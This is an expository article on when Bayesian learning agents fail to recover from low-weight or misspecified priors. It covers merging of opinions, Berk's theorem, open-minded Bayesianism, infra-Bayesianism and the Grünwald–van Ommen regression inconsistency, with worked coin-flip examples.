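# When learning agents cannot recover from a wrong model of the world

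## How Bayesian learners update and when they can recover

A learning agent is a system, such as a person, a forecasting program or a robot, that forms expectations from what it observes and may act on them. Every agent starts out treating some possibilities as likely and others as unlikely, and it leaves some out altogether. Experience usually corrects bad starting assumptions, but an agent may need more observations than it will ever get, or may keep making the same mistake no matter how many it gets. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied this failure. Much of the theory concerns Bayesian learners, which express their assumptions as probabilities and update them using Bayes' rule, so researchers can calculate exactly how data change those assumptions.

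### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, and these weights, which sum to one, form the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. To update, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one. The new weights form the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

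Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a learner starts with a weight of 0.5 on the true hypothesis and 0.5 on the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the first flip comes up heads, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of heads under that hypothesis. This gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the true hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the false one. After rescaling, the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58.

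With two hypotheses it is easier to track the ratio of the weights, which is the odds. The rescaling then drops out and Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Each head multiplies the odds for the truth by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Seven heads and three tails, in any order, multiply them by about 2.3.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A head adds 0.336 to the log-odds and a tail takes away 0.511, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends this form because a given piece of evidence then moves every learner the same distance, wherever the learner began. Since the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the average gain per flip is

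0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 nats

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the fair coin from the true one. In general, the KL divergence is the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over another. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping them can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

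### Too little weight, and none

Now suppose the learner starts out almost sure that the coin is fair and gives the truth a probability of one in a million. The log-odds begin at −13.8 nats and rise by an average of 0.082 nats a flip, so they reach zero, or even odds, after about 168 flips. The number varies by chance, and most runs reach even odds after between 110 and 230 flips. About 56 more flips bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the truth.

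If the true hypothesis starts with a prior weight of 2^-1000, a decimal with some 300 zeros after the point, the learner needs about 8,400 flips to recover. That is only about 50 times as many as it needs for a weight of 2^-20, because the number of flips grows logarithmically as the prior weight shrinks. Weights as small as 2^-1000 arise when a learner halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit needed to write it down, since any hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits then gets that weight.

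If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of zero, it stays there, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. If it starts with any weight above zero, the prior has a grain of truth. Theorists care about this distinction because even a tiny positive weight can grow, but it can mislead because it leaves out how long that takes. In the coin example, a learner that sees a flip every second gets from 2^-1000 to even odds in under two and a half hours, but one that sees a flip a year is, for practical purposes, no better off than a learner that started at zero. Recovery therefore has to mean that predictions or actions become correct within the time that matters.

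### How much error a small weight costs

The learner can predict by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, using their current weights, instead of choosing one hypothesis. This average is called a mixture. With a weight of one in a million on the truth, the mixture's first forecast for heads is slightly above 50%. The forecast rises to 70% as the weight shifts to the truth.

A standard result limits the total error of a Bayesian mixture's forecasts. Each forecast's error is the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over the possible outcomes. If the true model has prior weight w, the expected total error is at most ln(1/w), even over an unlimited run of observations.

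Hutter (2007) gives the argument in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum over hypotheses, to which the true hypothesis contributes w times the true probability. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w times the true one, so the log of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the sequence. On average, this log ratio equals the sum of the KL divergences between the true and predicted distributions at each step. Each divergence is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the expected sum of squared errors is also at most ln(1/w).

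In the coin example, the total error can come close to this ceiling. A learner that forecasts 50% makes a squared error of 0.04 on the probability of heads and 0.04 on the probability of tails, or 0.08 per flip. Over 168 flips, this would add up to 13.4, compared with a ceiling of 13.8.

| Prior weight of the truth | Average flips to even odds | Ceiling on total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.7 |
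| 1/100 | 56 | 4.6 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 168 | 13.8 |
| 2^-1000 | about 8,400 | 693 |
| 0 | never | none |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, gives an even simpler bound on the number of wrong guesses when the process is deterministic. Each time the mixture's best guess is wrong, the probability it assigns to the true sequence falls by at least half. That probability can't drop below the truth's weight w, so if w is one in a million, the mixture makes at most 19 wrong guesses in total.

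*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) concludes that a mixture performs well as long as the prior weight of the truth is not zero. This is right for a learner with unlimited time. But for a learner that sees 1,000 flips and gives the truth a weight of 2^-1000, the bound on total error is 693. Forecasting 50% on every flip produces a total error of 80, so the learner can satisfy the bound while learning almost nothing.

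### When the truth is missing from the list

The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the prior gives any weight. If the true process is outside it, the prior is misspecified. A prior that gives the true process a weight of 2^-1000 underweights it but is not misspecified. Suppose the learner considers only a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, while the real coin lands heads 70% of the time. The posterior weight on the 60% coin goes to one, because its KL divergence from the truth is 0.022 nats per flip, against 0.082 for the fair coin, so each flip adds on average 0.061 nats in its favour.

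The same thing happens in many larger models, for a reason that *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) explains. A model's expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the truth, so the model that fits best in the long run is also the closest one. The argument needs conditions, chiefly that average log-likelihoods converge to their expected values across the whole class at once. A learner is consistent if, as data grow, its posterior concentrates on the truth or, under misspecification, on the hypothesis in the class with the smallest KL divergence from it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a misspecified prior comes with no guarantees in general. Some guarantees can be proved if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical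 pattern, but Kosoy thinks realistic environments are not ergodic.

The harm from the missing hypothesis depends on the learner's task. If the task is only to guess heads or tails, a learner that settles on 60% guesses heads every time, just as someone who knew the coin's true bias would. But if it has to price bets, it will undervalue bets on heads forever.

The natural remedy is to widen the mixture to include the 70% coin. If the learner spreads its prior evenly over a million hypotheses, the truth starts with a weight of one in a million, which by the arithmetic above does little damage to its forecasts. The learner can even spread its prior smoothly over every bias between 0 and 1. No single value then has positive weight, so the learner will always give probability zero to the claim that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7. Its forecasts still converge to 70%, because the weight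 concentrates in an ever narrower band around 0.7. Hutter shows that for families like this one the cumulative KL divergence has no fixed ceiling, but grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. In a one-parameter family like this, giving the true value zero prior weight therefore does little damage to prediction as long as there is plenty of weight on either side. The learner stuck at 60% cannot recover because its prior also gives no weight to the values near the truth.

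### Merging of opinions, and flips that never happen

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result on Bayesian recovery, the merging of opinions theorem. If a learner gives probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero, then with probability one its forecasts of the entire remaining future come to agree with the true probabilities. A grain of truth is enough to meet the theorem's condition. *Essays on Learning and Induction* outlines a version for two people, in which Bayesians who assign probability zero to the same events are both certain that shared evidence will bring their posteriors together.

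*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing when the condition fails. The theorem also doesn't limit how long merging can take, since a weight of 2^-1000 satisfies the condition as well as a weight of one half.

It has another limit, which matters more once the learner acts. The forecasts that become accurate are only those of what the agent will observe while it follows its own policy, the rule that gives its next action for every history of actions and observations. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent the same bet every day: win 0.80 on heads, lose 1 on tails. The coin is flipped only if the agent accepts. With a fair coin the bet loses 0.10 on average, and with the real coin it gains 0.26. An agent that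 considers only the next bet will accept if its weight on the truth is above roughly 0.28. If its weight starts at 0.20, it declines and sees no flip. Because "no flip" is equally probable on both hypotheses, its weight stays at 0.20 and it declines every later bet too.

This agent began with 200,000 times the weight that was enough for recovery in 168 flips, but it never learns. The merging theorem still holds, since the agent correctly predicts that it will see no flips. Leike's thesis explains that, in general, merging teaches an agent the value of the actions it takes, but not necessarily the value of those it doesn't take. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's research programme, gives the same warning about the theorem.

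Seeing the coin flipped would help the agent more than adding hypotheses, since the right one is already on its list with substantial weight. Somebody else could toss the coin in view of the agent, or the agent could accept a few bets that seem bad to learn how the coin behaves. A more patient agent might accept those bets unprompted if it expected enough future bets to make up for the likely losses.

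### Learners that only approximate the rule

All of this assumes that the learner carries out Bayes' rule exactly. That is easy with two coins but usually not with a class of millions of programs, and real systems take shortcuts that can change the outcome. Even the number format can prevent recovery. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is 2^-149, so a learner that stores its weights directly in that format rounds a prior of 2^-1000 to zero and never recovers, whereas with exact arithmetic it would recover after 8,400 flips. Storing logarithms of the weights avoids the problem.

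Trained neural networks approximate Bayesian prediction in a way that is much harder to inspect. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that when a predictor is only close to the exact mixture, the extra error can grow in proportion to 1/w rather than log(1/w), so a small weight w can lead to much more error. Widening the mixture can even increase the error if it leaves each hypothesis with a smaller weight.

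### Three meanings of "dogmatic"

Writers on this subject call stubborn agents "dogmatic", but they don't all mean the same thing. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Here, "dogmatic" means assigning probability one to a false assumption. Such an agent can only work with hypotheses simple enough to compute, so from the start it assigns probability zero to a world too complex for any of them.

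*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses "dogmatic" for a prior it constructs for AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment. The prior rules out none of these environments, but under it the agent expects new actions to turn out badly and so avoids them. This problem is closer to that of the agent that keeps declining the bet than to that of a learner whose prior excludes the truth.

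The economist Cuimin Ba uses "dogmatic" in a milder sense. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a "dogmatic modeler" is an agent that relies on a single model throughout, whereas a "switcher" drops its model when a competitor fits the data sufficiently better. Such a dogmatic modeler may have the right model and learn perfectly well.

Unless attributed to a particular author, "dogmatic" below describes an agent that will not move toward the truth on any data it will actually see. By this definition, the agent that starts at 0.20 and turns down every bet is dogmatic, but the learner that assigns the 70% coin a starting probability of one in a million is not, provided that someone keeps flipping the coin.

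## A coin-flip predictor whose hypotheses exclude the truth

A learner that spreads its prior evenly over every bias between 0 and 1 can learn the bias of any coin. But it assigns probability one to the bias never changing and to each flip being independent of earlier flips. If the flips follow a pattern, the prior is misspecified, even though it covers infinitely many biases.

### Laplace's rule on two patterned sequences

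This learner's forecasts follow a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession. After n flips, h of them heads, its probability of heads on the next flip is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to two sequences that involve no chance. In the first, heads and tails strictly alternate, starting with heads. After an even number of flips, the forecast probability of heads is exactly 1/2. After an odd number, there has been one extra head, so the forecast is a little higher (2/3 after one flip, 3/5 after three and 51/101 after 99), even though the next flip is always tails. The forecast converges to 1/2, the best approximation that a fixed bias allows, but that is still a poor forecast for a completely predictable sequence.

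The second sequence comes in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Flips so far | Block just ended | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 2 tails | 1 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 6/9 = 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 6/17 = 0.353 | 16 heads |
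| 31 | 16 heads | 21 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 32 tails | 21 | 22/65 = 0.338 | 64 heads |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 341 | 342/1,025 = 0.334 | 1,024 heads |

The forecast is exactly 2/3 after every block of heads and approaches 1/3 after blocks of tails, so it is most wrong when a new block begins. The forecast takes about a third of the new block to return to 1/2, and because each block is twice as long as the last, the stretches of bad forecasts also double. The learner also grows more confident. After 1,023 flips, just before a run of 1,024 heads, it is about 95% sure that the bias lies between 0.30 and 0.36.

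A slightly wider hypothesis class removes most of the error. Suppose the learner keeps two tallies, one for flips that follow a head and one for flips that follow a tail, and applies Laplace's rule to each. On the alternating sequence, it favours the correct side from the fourth flip onwards. On the blocks, it favours the wrong side only nine times in the first 1,023 flips, compared with 341 times for the original rule. The class still excludes the true hypothesis, that the blocks double in length, so the learner never predicts a switch, but switches are rare.

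### Two wrong hypotheses and a fair coin

An agent's beliefs can also swing forever when the world is stable. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. The coin is actually fair. The agent's first forecast is the average of the two, 50%, which is correct.

Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds 0.405 nats to the log-odds, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. After n flips, the typical gap between the number of heads and tails is about √n. After 10,000 flips that is 100, which puts the log-odds at 40.5 nats, or odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. A surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails makes the agent 99% sure of one hypothesis, and the chance that it is at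 least that sure after 10,000 flips is about 91%.

Chance determines which hypothesis the agent favours, and the favoured hypothesis can change. If the agent favours the 60% coin after 10,000 flips, there is a one in three chance that it favours the 40% coin after 40,000. The walk keeps returning to zero, but at longer and longer intervals, so the agent spends most of its time nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

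Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, explains the overconfidence using coins with a 45% and a 55% chance of heads. As the number of flips n grows, the difference in average fit per flip shrinks towards zero, at about 1/√n. But Bayes' rule uses the total difference, which is n times the average and so grows like √n. Giordano adds that this factor of n is hard to give up, because without something like it a learner couldn't pick the better of two models when the real difference between them is very small.

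The same behaviour occurs outside coin flipping. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that when two wrong models fit equally well, the posterior weight of the first ends up near 1 with probability one half and near 0 otherwise. The models need only fit about equally well for the amount of data at hand. Huggins and Miller cite cases from evolutionary biology, where researchers had encountered the problem when reconstructing family trees of species.

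### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior's weight ends up, under certain conditions, inside a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite class of hypotheses and independent draws from one fixed distribution, where the set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The set may contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it.

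The agent with the 40% and 60% coins meets these conditions. Both hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.020 nats per flip from the fair coin, so both belong to the set. The theorem holds, but here it establishes only that the weight stays on the two hypotheses where it began.

If the real coin lands heads 51% of the time, the set shrinks to the 60% coin and the agent converges on it, though this may take thousands of flips. The chance that the agent favours the 40% coin is about 38% after 100 flips, 15% after 2,500 and 2% after 10,000.

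This version of the theorem doesn't cover Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence, because the flips aren't independent draws. The posterior still concentrates at a bias of 1/2, as the theorem would predict. The share of heads converges to one half, so the average log-likelihood of each bias converges too, and it is highest for a bias of 1/2. On the doubling blocks, the averages never converge. The best-fitting bias is about 2/3 at the end of each block of heads and about 1/3 at the end of each block of tails, so no hypothesis is closest in the long run.

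Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that the posterior settles on one point under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes the coin of unknown bias. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theorem to much richer classes, proving that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth. Their result also needs conditions, and in a linear regression discussed below, the posterior misses the best model in its class.

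### Filling the gap, or updating more slowly

If the agent considers only two possible biases for a coin, the simplest fix is to add every bias between them, so that its hypotheses include the true one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes this point with hypotheses of 20% and 80%.

However, adding the values in between doesn't always add the truth. In an example from *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), half the data come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, each with a variance of 1. The combined data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. A learner that considers only the two centres wanders between them, just as the agent wanders between its two coins. A learner that considers every possible centre, but still assumes a variance of 1, correctly settles on a mean of 0 but becomes certain that the data have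 half their actual variance. A statistician would notice the mismatch by comparing the model's forecasts with the data, but that check isn't part of Bayes' rule.

Another option is to keep the hypotheses and change the update. Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × Bayesian update

If γ shrinks as data accumulate, for instance as 1/n, the agent's forecast converges to the best forecast that any mixture of its hypotheses can give. With coins of 40% and 60%, that is the 50% forecast of an even mixture. But if an agent only discounts the evidence, by raising each likelihood to a fixed power below one, and one hypothesis fits best, it still ends up relying on that hypothesis alone, as an ordinary Bayesian does.

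Huggins and Miller instead resample the data about 100 times, compute a posterior for each sample and average the results. If the samples grow at a suitable rate, more slowly than the full dataset, two equally good models end up with equal weight, but confidence is slightly lower when one of the models is correct. The proofs for both methods assume independent draws, so they don't cover the doubling blocks.

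### Adding hypotheses along the way

A person watching heads and tails alternate would soon stop assuming that the flips are independent and think of a new hypothesis, but an ordinary Bayesian has no way to add one. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism in which the agent starts with a short list of hypotheses and adds others as somebody proposes them. In some versions, the agent also sets aside part of its prior for a "catch-all", meaning everything nobody has thought of yet, and gives some of that probability to each new hypothesis.

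Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, showed that an open-minded Bayesian agent is sure to learn the truth once the true hypothesis is on its list, if the number of new hypotheses has a finite limit. The agent then eventually becomes an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability. If new hypotheses never stop arriving, none of the original versions of open-minded Bayesianism guarantees convergence.

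The simplest failure occurs when the agent may give new hypotheses any weight. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has the true hypothesis. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis that the next flip is certain to be tails, and the agent gives each one a weight of 0.2. Each time, the agent's forecast for tails is at least 20%, when it should be 10%.

Limiting newcomers to a finite reserve of prior weight does not solve this, because somebody can write a hypothesis to fit the past. Suppose that after 30 flips of a fair coin a new hypothesis "predicts" all 30 results with certainty. Its likelihood is 2^30 times that of the truth. Even if its prior is a million times smaller, the agent will favour it by about 1,000 to 1 and adopt its prediction for the next flip. The same multiplication that lets a true hypothesis overcome a small prior also works for a false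 one tailored to the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct an endless stream of such hypotheses, spaced far enough apart that the agent's forecasts never converge.

In Sterkenburg and de Heide's own version, which they call forward-looking, the agent treats a new hypothesis as though it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis enters with a weight equal to its prior. That prior comes out of a limited reserve. They prove that with these two rules the agent's forecasts for the next flip converge to the true probabilities, with probability one, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

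One objection is that the agent throws away good evidence. If someone thinks of strict alternation after 1,000 alternating flips, those flips ought to count in its favour. Others reply that this would use the same data twice, first to suggest the hypothesis and then to confirm it. In this example, ignoring the old flips delays the agent only slightly. If the new hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.01 against a learner using Laplace's rule, its odds roughly double with each flip, and it is ahead after seven.

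The theorem is also limited to forecasts of the next flip. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that it extends to the whole future but have not proved this. The proof also assumes that a rule fixed in advance determines, from the data, which new hypotheses are added and what weights they get, which fits awkwardly with the idea of unforeseen discovery. Above all, someone has to propose the true hypothesis. The theory doesn't cover where proposals come from or when the agent should look for them, though Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a poor fit between the data and the current hypotheses could prompt a search.

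### Planning for the worst member of a set

Vanessa Kosoy, with Alex Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that may never be able to state the true hypothesis. The motivation, which Kosoy expressed in the remark about low computational complexity, is that the world contains the agent and much else, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will capture all of it.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, which can describe one aspect of the world without specifying the rest. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis contains every distribution with that property, whatever it implies about the other bits. The host, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't use a mixture over the whole set. Kosoy answered that a mixture averages to a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities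 to the other bits too. If those bits are too complex for the agent to compute, it has no reason to trust the probabilities.

The agent has a prior over these sets. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in each set, then averages these worst cases across the sets, weighted by its prior. It chooses the policy with the highest average.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each has an independent 50% chance of being "yes". An opponent called Omega picks one question to ask. The player may bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is very good at predicting both the true answers and the player's bets.

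Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer has no effect on whether it will be right. He expects to win half the time, for an average gain of

0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05

so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time. His true average is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

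Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever bets she plans, one of these ways makes her lose on average. For example, if she plans to answer "yes" to both questions, the worst case is that Omega asks one whose answer is "no" whenever one is available, which gives her −0.475. She therefore declines to bet, which gives her zero.

The example shows less than it seems to, because a wider mixture would help Bob too if he played repeatedly. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong. His losses raise that weight, and he stops betting after about 18 rounds, having lost about 8.5 on average. To do this he has to give up his assumption that his answer makes no difference, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats that as an odd view of cause and effect. Ingrid's refusal also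 depends on Omega foreseeing her answers however she picks them. If she could toss a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time and gain 0.05 a round.

Planning for the worst can lead an agent to decline profitable bets when nobody is hostile. Suppose Ingrid also considers it possible that the questions come up at random. She will bet only if her weight on that hypothesis is above about 0.90. If she declines and nobody reveals the answers, she has no results to learn from, like the agent in the previous section that turned down every coin flip. Kosoy acknowledges that the approach is "sort of pessimistic".

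Updating is also harder. The natural method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but Kosoy explained that the agent may then abandon its own plan. A plan that guards against the worst case may accept a loss in one situation to avoid a larger loss in another. Once the first situation arises and the agent forgets the other, the loss no longer seems worthwhile. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel use more complicated objects that record what would have happened otherwise.

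*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the approach as a solution to misspecification. As Kosoy described it on AXRP, the approach guarantees that the agent will learn and exploit a regularity if the real world belongs to one of its sets. This requires much less than having the exact truth among its hypotheses, but an agent whose sets all exclude the real world is still misspecified.

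Other critics dispute the diagnosis. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent can use only computable hypotheses without assuming that the world is computable. The agent can treat its hypotheses as advisers. However the data arise, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds any adviser's by at most the familiar ln(1/w), where w is now the adviser's prior weight.

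Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee on the doubling blocks. After 1,023 flips its total log loss is 654 nats, compared with 651 for the best fixed bias in hindsight and 709 for a constant forecast of 50%. The rule predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but every hypothesis in the class predicts poorly. Demski and Garrabrant stress that such a guarantee covers only predictions. When the class excludes the truth, the posterior can oscillate forever, and the known results on how well AIXI acts no longer apply.

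A reader's comment on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* challenges the idea that an agent must be able to simulate a process to learn it. The reader imagines a function that follows one of two rules for every network of points and lines. It returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own test case can identify the rule by testing one network of n points that are all linked to one another. The first rule gives n, and the second gives 1.

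Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial, because such cases are rare outside contrived examples. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe, but offers no proof. Also, in the reader's example, a learner that has identified the function still can't predict its output efficiently, because it has no efficient way to compute the number for the next large network.

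## A linear regression where the posterior misses the best model

Under the conditions of Berk's theorem and its extensions, a posterior over wrong hypotheses ends up near those closest to the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated linear regression with standard priors and found a case where this does not happen at ordinary sample sizes. In their simplest experiment, the best model in the class was also the simplest and had the most prior weight, but the posterior moved away from it as the data came in.

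### Points that lie exactly on the line

Linear regression predicts a number y by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. If the inputs are built from powers of a single number x, the prediction is a polynomial curve. The polynomial's degree, its highest power, limits how much the curve can bend.

Grünwald and van Ommen generated each data point by flipping a fair coin. On heads, they drew x uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise with a mean of zero. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The average of y is zero for every x, so the correct curve is the flat line y = 0.

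The learner considered 51 models, with degrees from 0 to 50. Each model assumes that the data scatter around its curve with normally distributed noise whose variance is the same for every x. The assumption of equal variance is false, because there is no noise at x = 0 and a lot elsewhere. The prior weight of degree p was proportional to 1/((p + 2) ln²(p + 2)), which gives degree 0 about 56% of the total.

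The best hypothesis is the degree-0 flat line at zero, with a noise variance halfway between the two true variances. It has the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest expected squared error, and it correctly predicts the size of that error.

After 100 points, about 50 of them at the origin, the learner's average curve passed through the origin but strayed far from zero on both sides because it fit the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at the origin, which lay exactly on the correct line, and trained the same learner on the rest, it performed very well. They call the removed points "in-liers", in contrast to the outliers that usually cause trouble in regression.

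### The errors, and a control

The main experiments replaced the powers of x with up to 50 independent, normally distributed inputs. The true relationship was

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

so the best model used the first four inputs and ignored the rest. Again, half the points had zero for every input and for y. The other half had a noise variance of 1/20. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs.

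The longer 2014 version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports that the learner's squared error was roughly three times that of the best model up to about 100 data points. The posterior favoured models with too many inputs, and the learner underestimated its own errors. Its performance recovered only with much more data.

In the control run, every point was informative and the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, which equals the average variance in the first experiment. The same learner with the same prior now found the four relevant inputs and estimated its own accuracy correctly. Allowing up to 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference to the control, but it greatly delayed recovery in the experiment with in-liers.

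The failure also occurs when the learner has only one model. Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the test with Bayesian ridge regression, using all 50 inputs and a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero. With the in-liers, the learner again predicted badly and overconfidently. It recovered very slowly, needing a far larger sample than a correct model would have.

### How a mixture of bad curves beats the best one

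Bayes' rule scores hypotheses by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the observed outcome. Lower is better, and the loss can be negative because a density can exceed one. For any single model in the class, log loss and squared error are linked:

expected log loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

Here σ² is the model's noise variance. For a given σ², a model with a lower log loss has a lower squared error. But the learner forecasts with a mixture of models, and the formula doesn't apply to mixtures.

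A simple example shows how the two measures can differ. Half the points lie at the origin. The other half have x = 1 or x = −1, and their y values are pure noise with variance 1/20. One forecaster uses the best single model. Another uses a flat line with a noise variance that is much too small. The third mixes many lines through the origin, all with that same small noise variance. The slopes of these lines have a mean of 0.3, although the correct slope is 0, and a variance of 0.0475.

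| Forecaster | Log loss at x = 0 | Log loss at x = ±1 | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line, noise variance 1/40 | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Flat line, noise variance 1/400 | −2.08 | 7.92 | 2.92 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of tilted lines, noise variance 1/400 each | −2.08 | 0.82 | −0.63 | 0.070 |

The mixture has the lowest log loss, although its squared error is 2.8 times that of the best model. Every line in it, used alone, would have an average log loss of at least 2.92. The lines do well together because they all meet at x = 0 and spread apart on either side. Their average forecast is therefore narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, like the real noise, and no single model in the class can produce such a forecast. This shape lowers the log loss near x = 0 by more than the wrong slope raises it elsewhere.

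The posterior would soon narrow if there were only one slope to learn, but with 50 coefficients it can stay spread out for much longer. After 50 points of the polynomial experiment, the variance of the learner's forecast at x = 0 was far below that of the best model, as in the example. In a run of the main experiment, the mixture's total log loss stayed below the best model's until about 100 points.

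Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A forecast with a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data, so the mixture compressed the data better than the best model in the class could. Hypercompression also explains how the learner can satisfy the earlier bound on a mixture's total log loss and still predict badly, because the bound doesn't cover squared error or require the posterior to settle near the best model.

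Hypercompression is also a warning sign. If one of the hypotheses were true, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to that hypothesis's probability would average one, so the chance of the mixture getting ahead by K nats would be at most e^−K. After about 90 data points, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead. The probability of such a lead is below one in ten trillion if the model and prior are right. The learner's forecasts contained overwhelming evidence against its assumptions, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

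Hypercompression can't happen if the class is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, because the best mixture is then a member too. For the learner with two possible coin biases, adding every bias in between was enough. For regression, the class would have to allow the noise at each x to follow any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Adding higher-degree polynomials also widens the class, but it makes the problem worse because the posterior can then spread over more models.

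### The proof behind the experiment

The idea came from classification, where a learner predicts labels instead of numbers. In papers from 2004 and 2007, Grünwald and John Langford proved that a Bayesian classifier with a misspecified model can keep failing forever. Their data also contained in-liers, and their class of hypotheses had infinitely many dimensions. When a model is wrong, the evidence separates good hypotheses from bad ones more slowly, so a bad one is more likely to lead by luck. In a large enough class, some bad hypothesis is always in the lead. In their proof, the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses, but which ones they are keeps changing.

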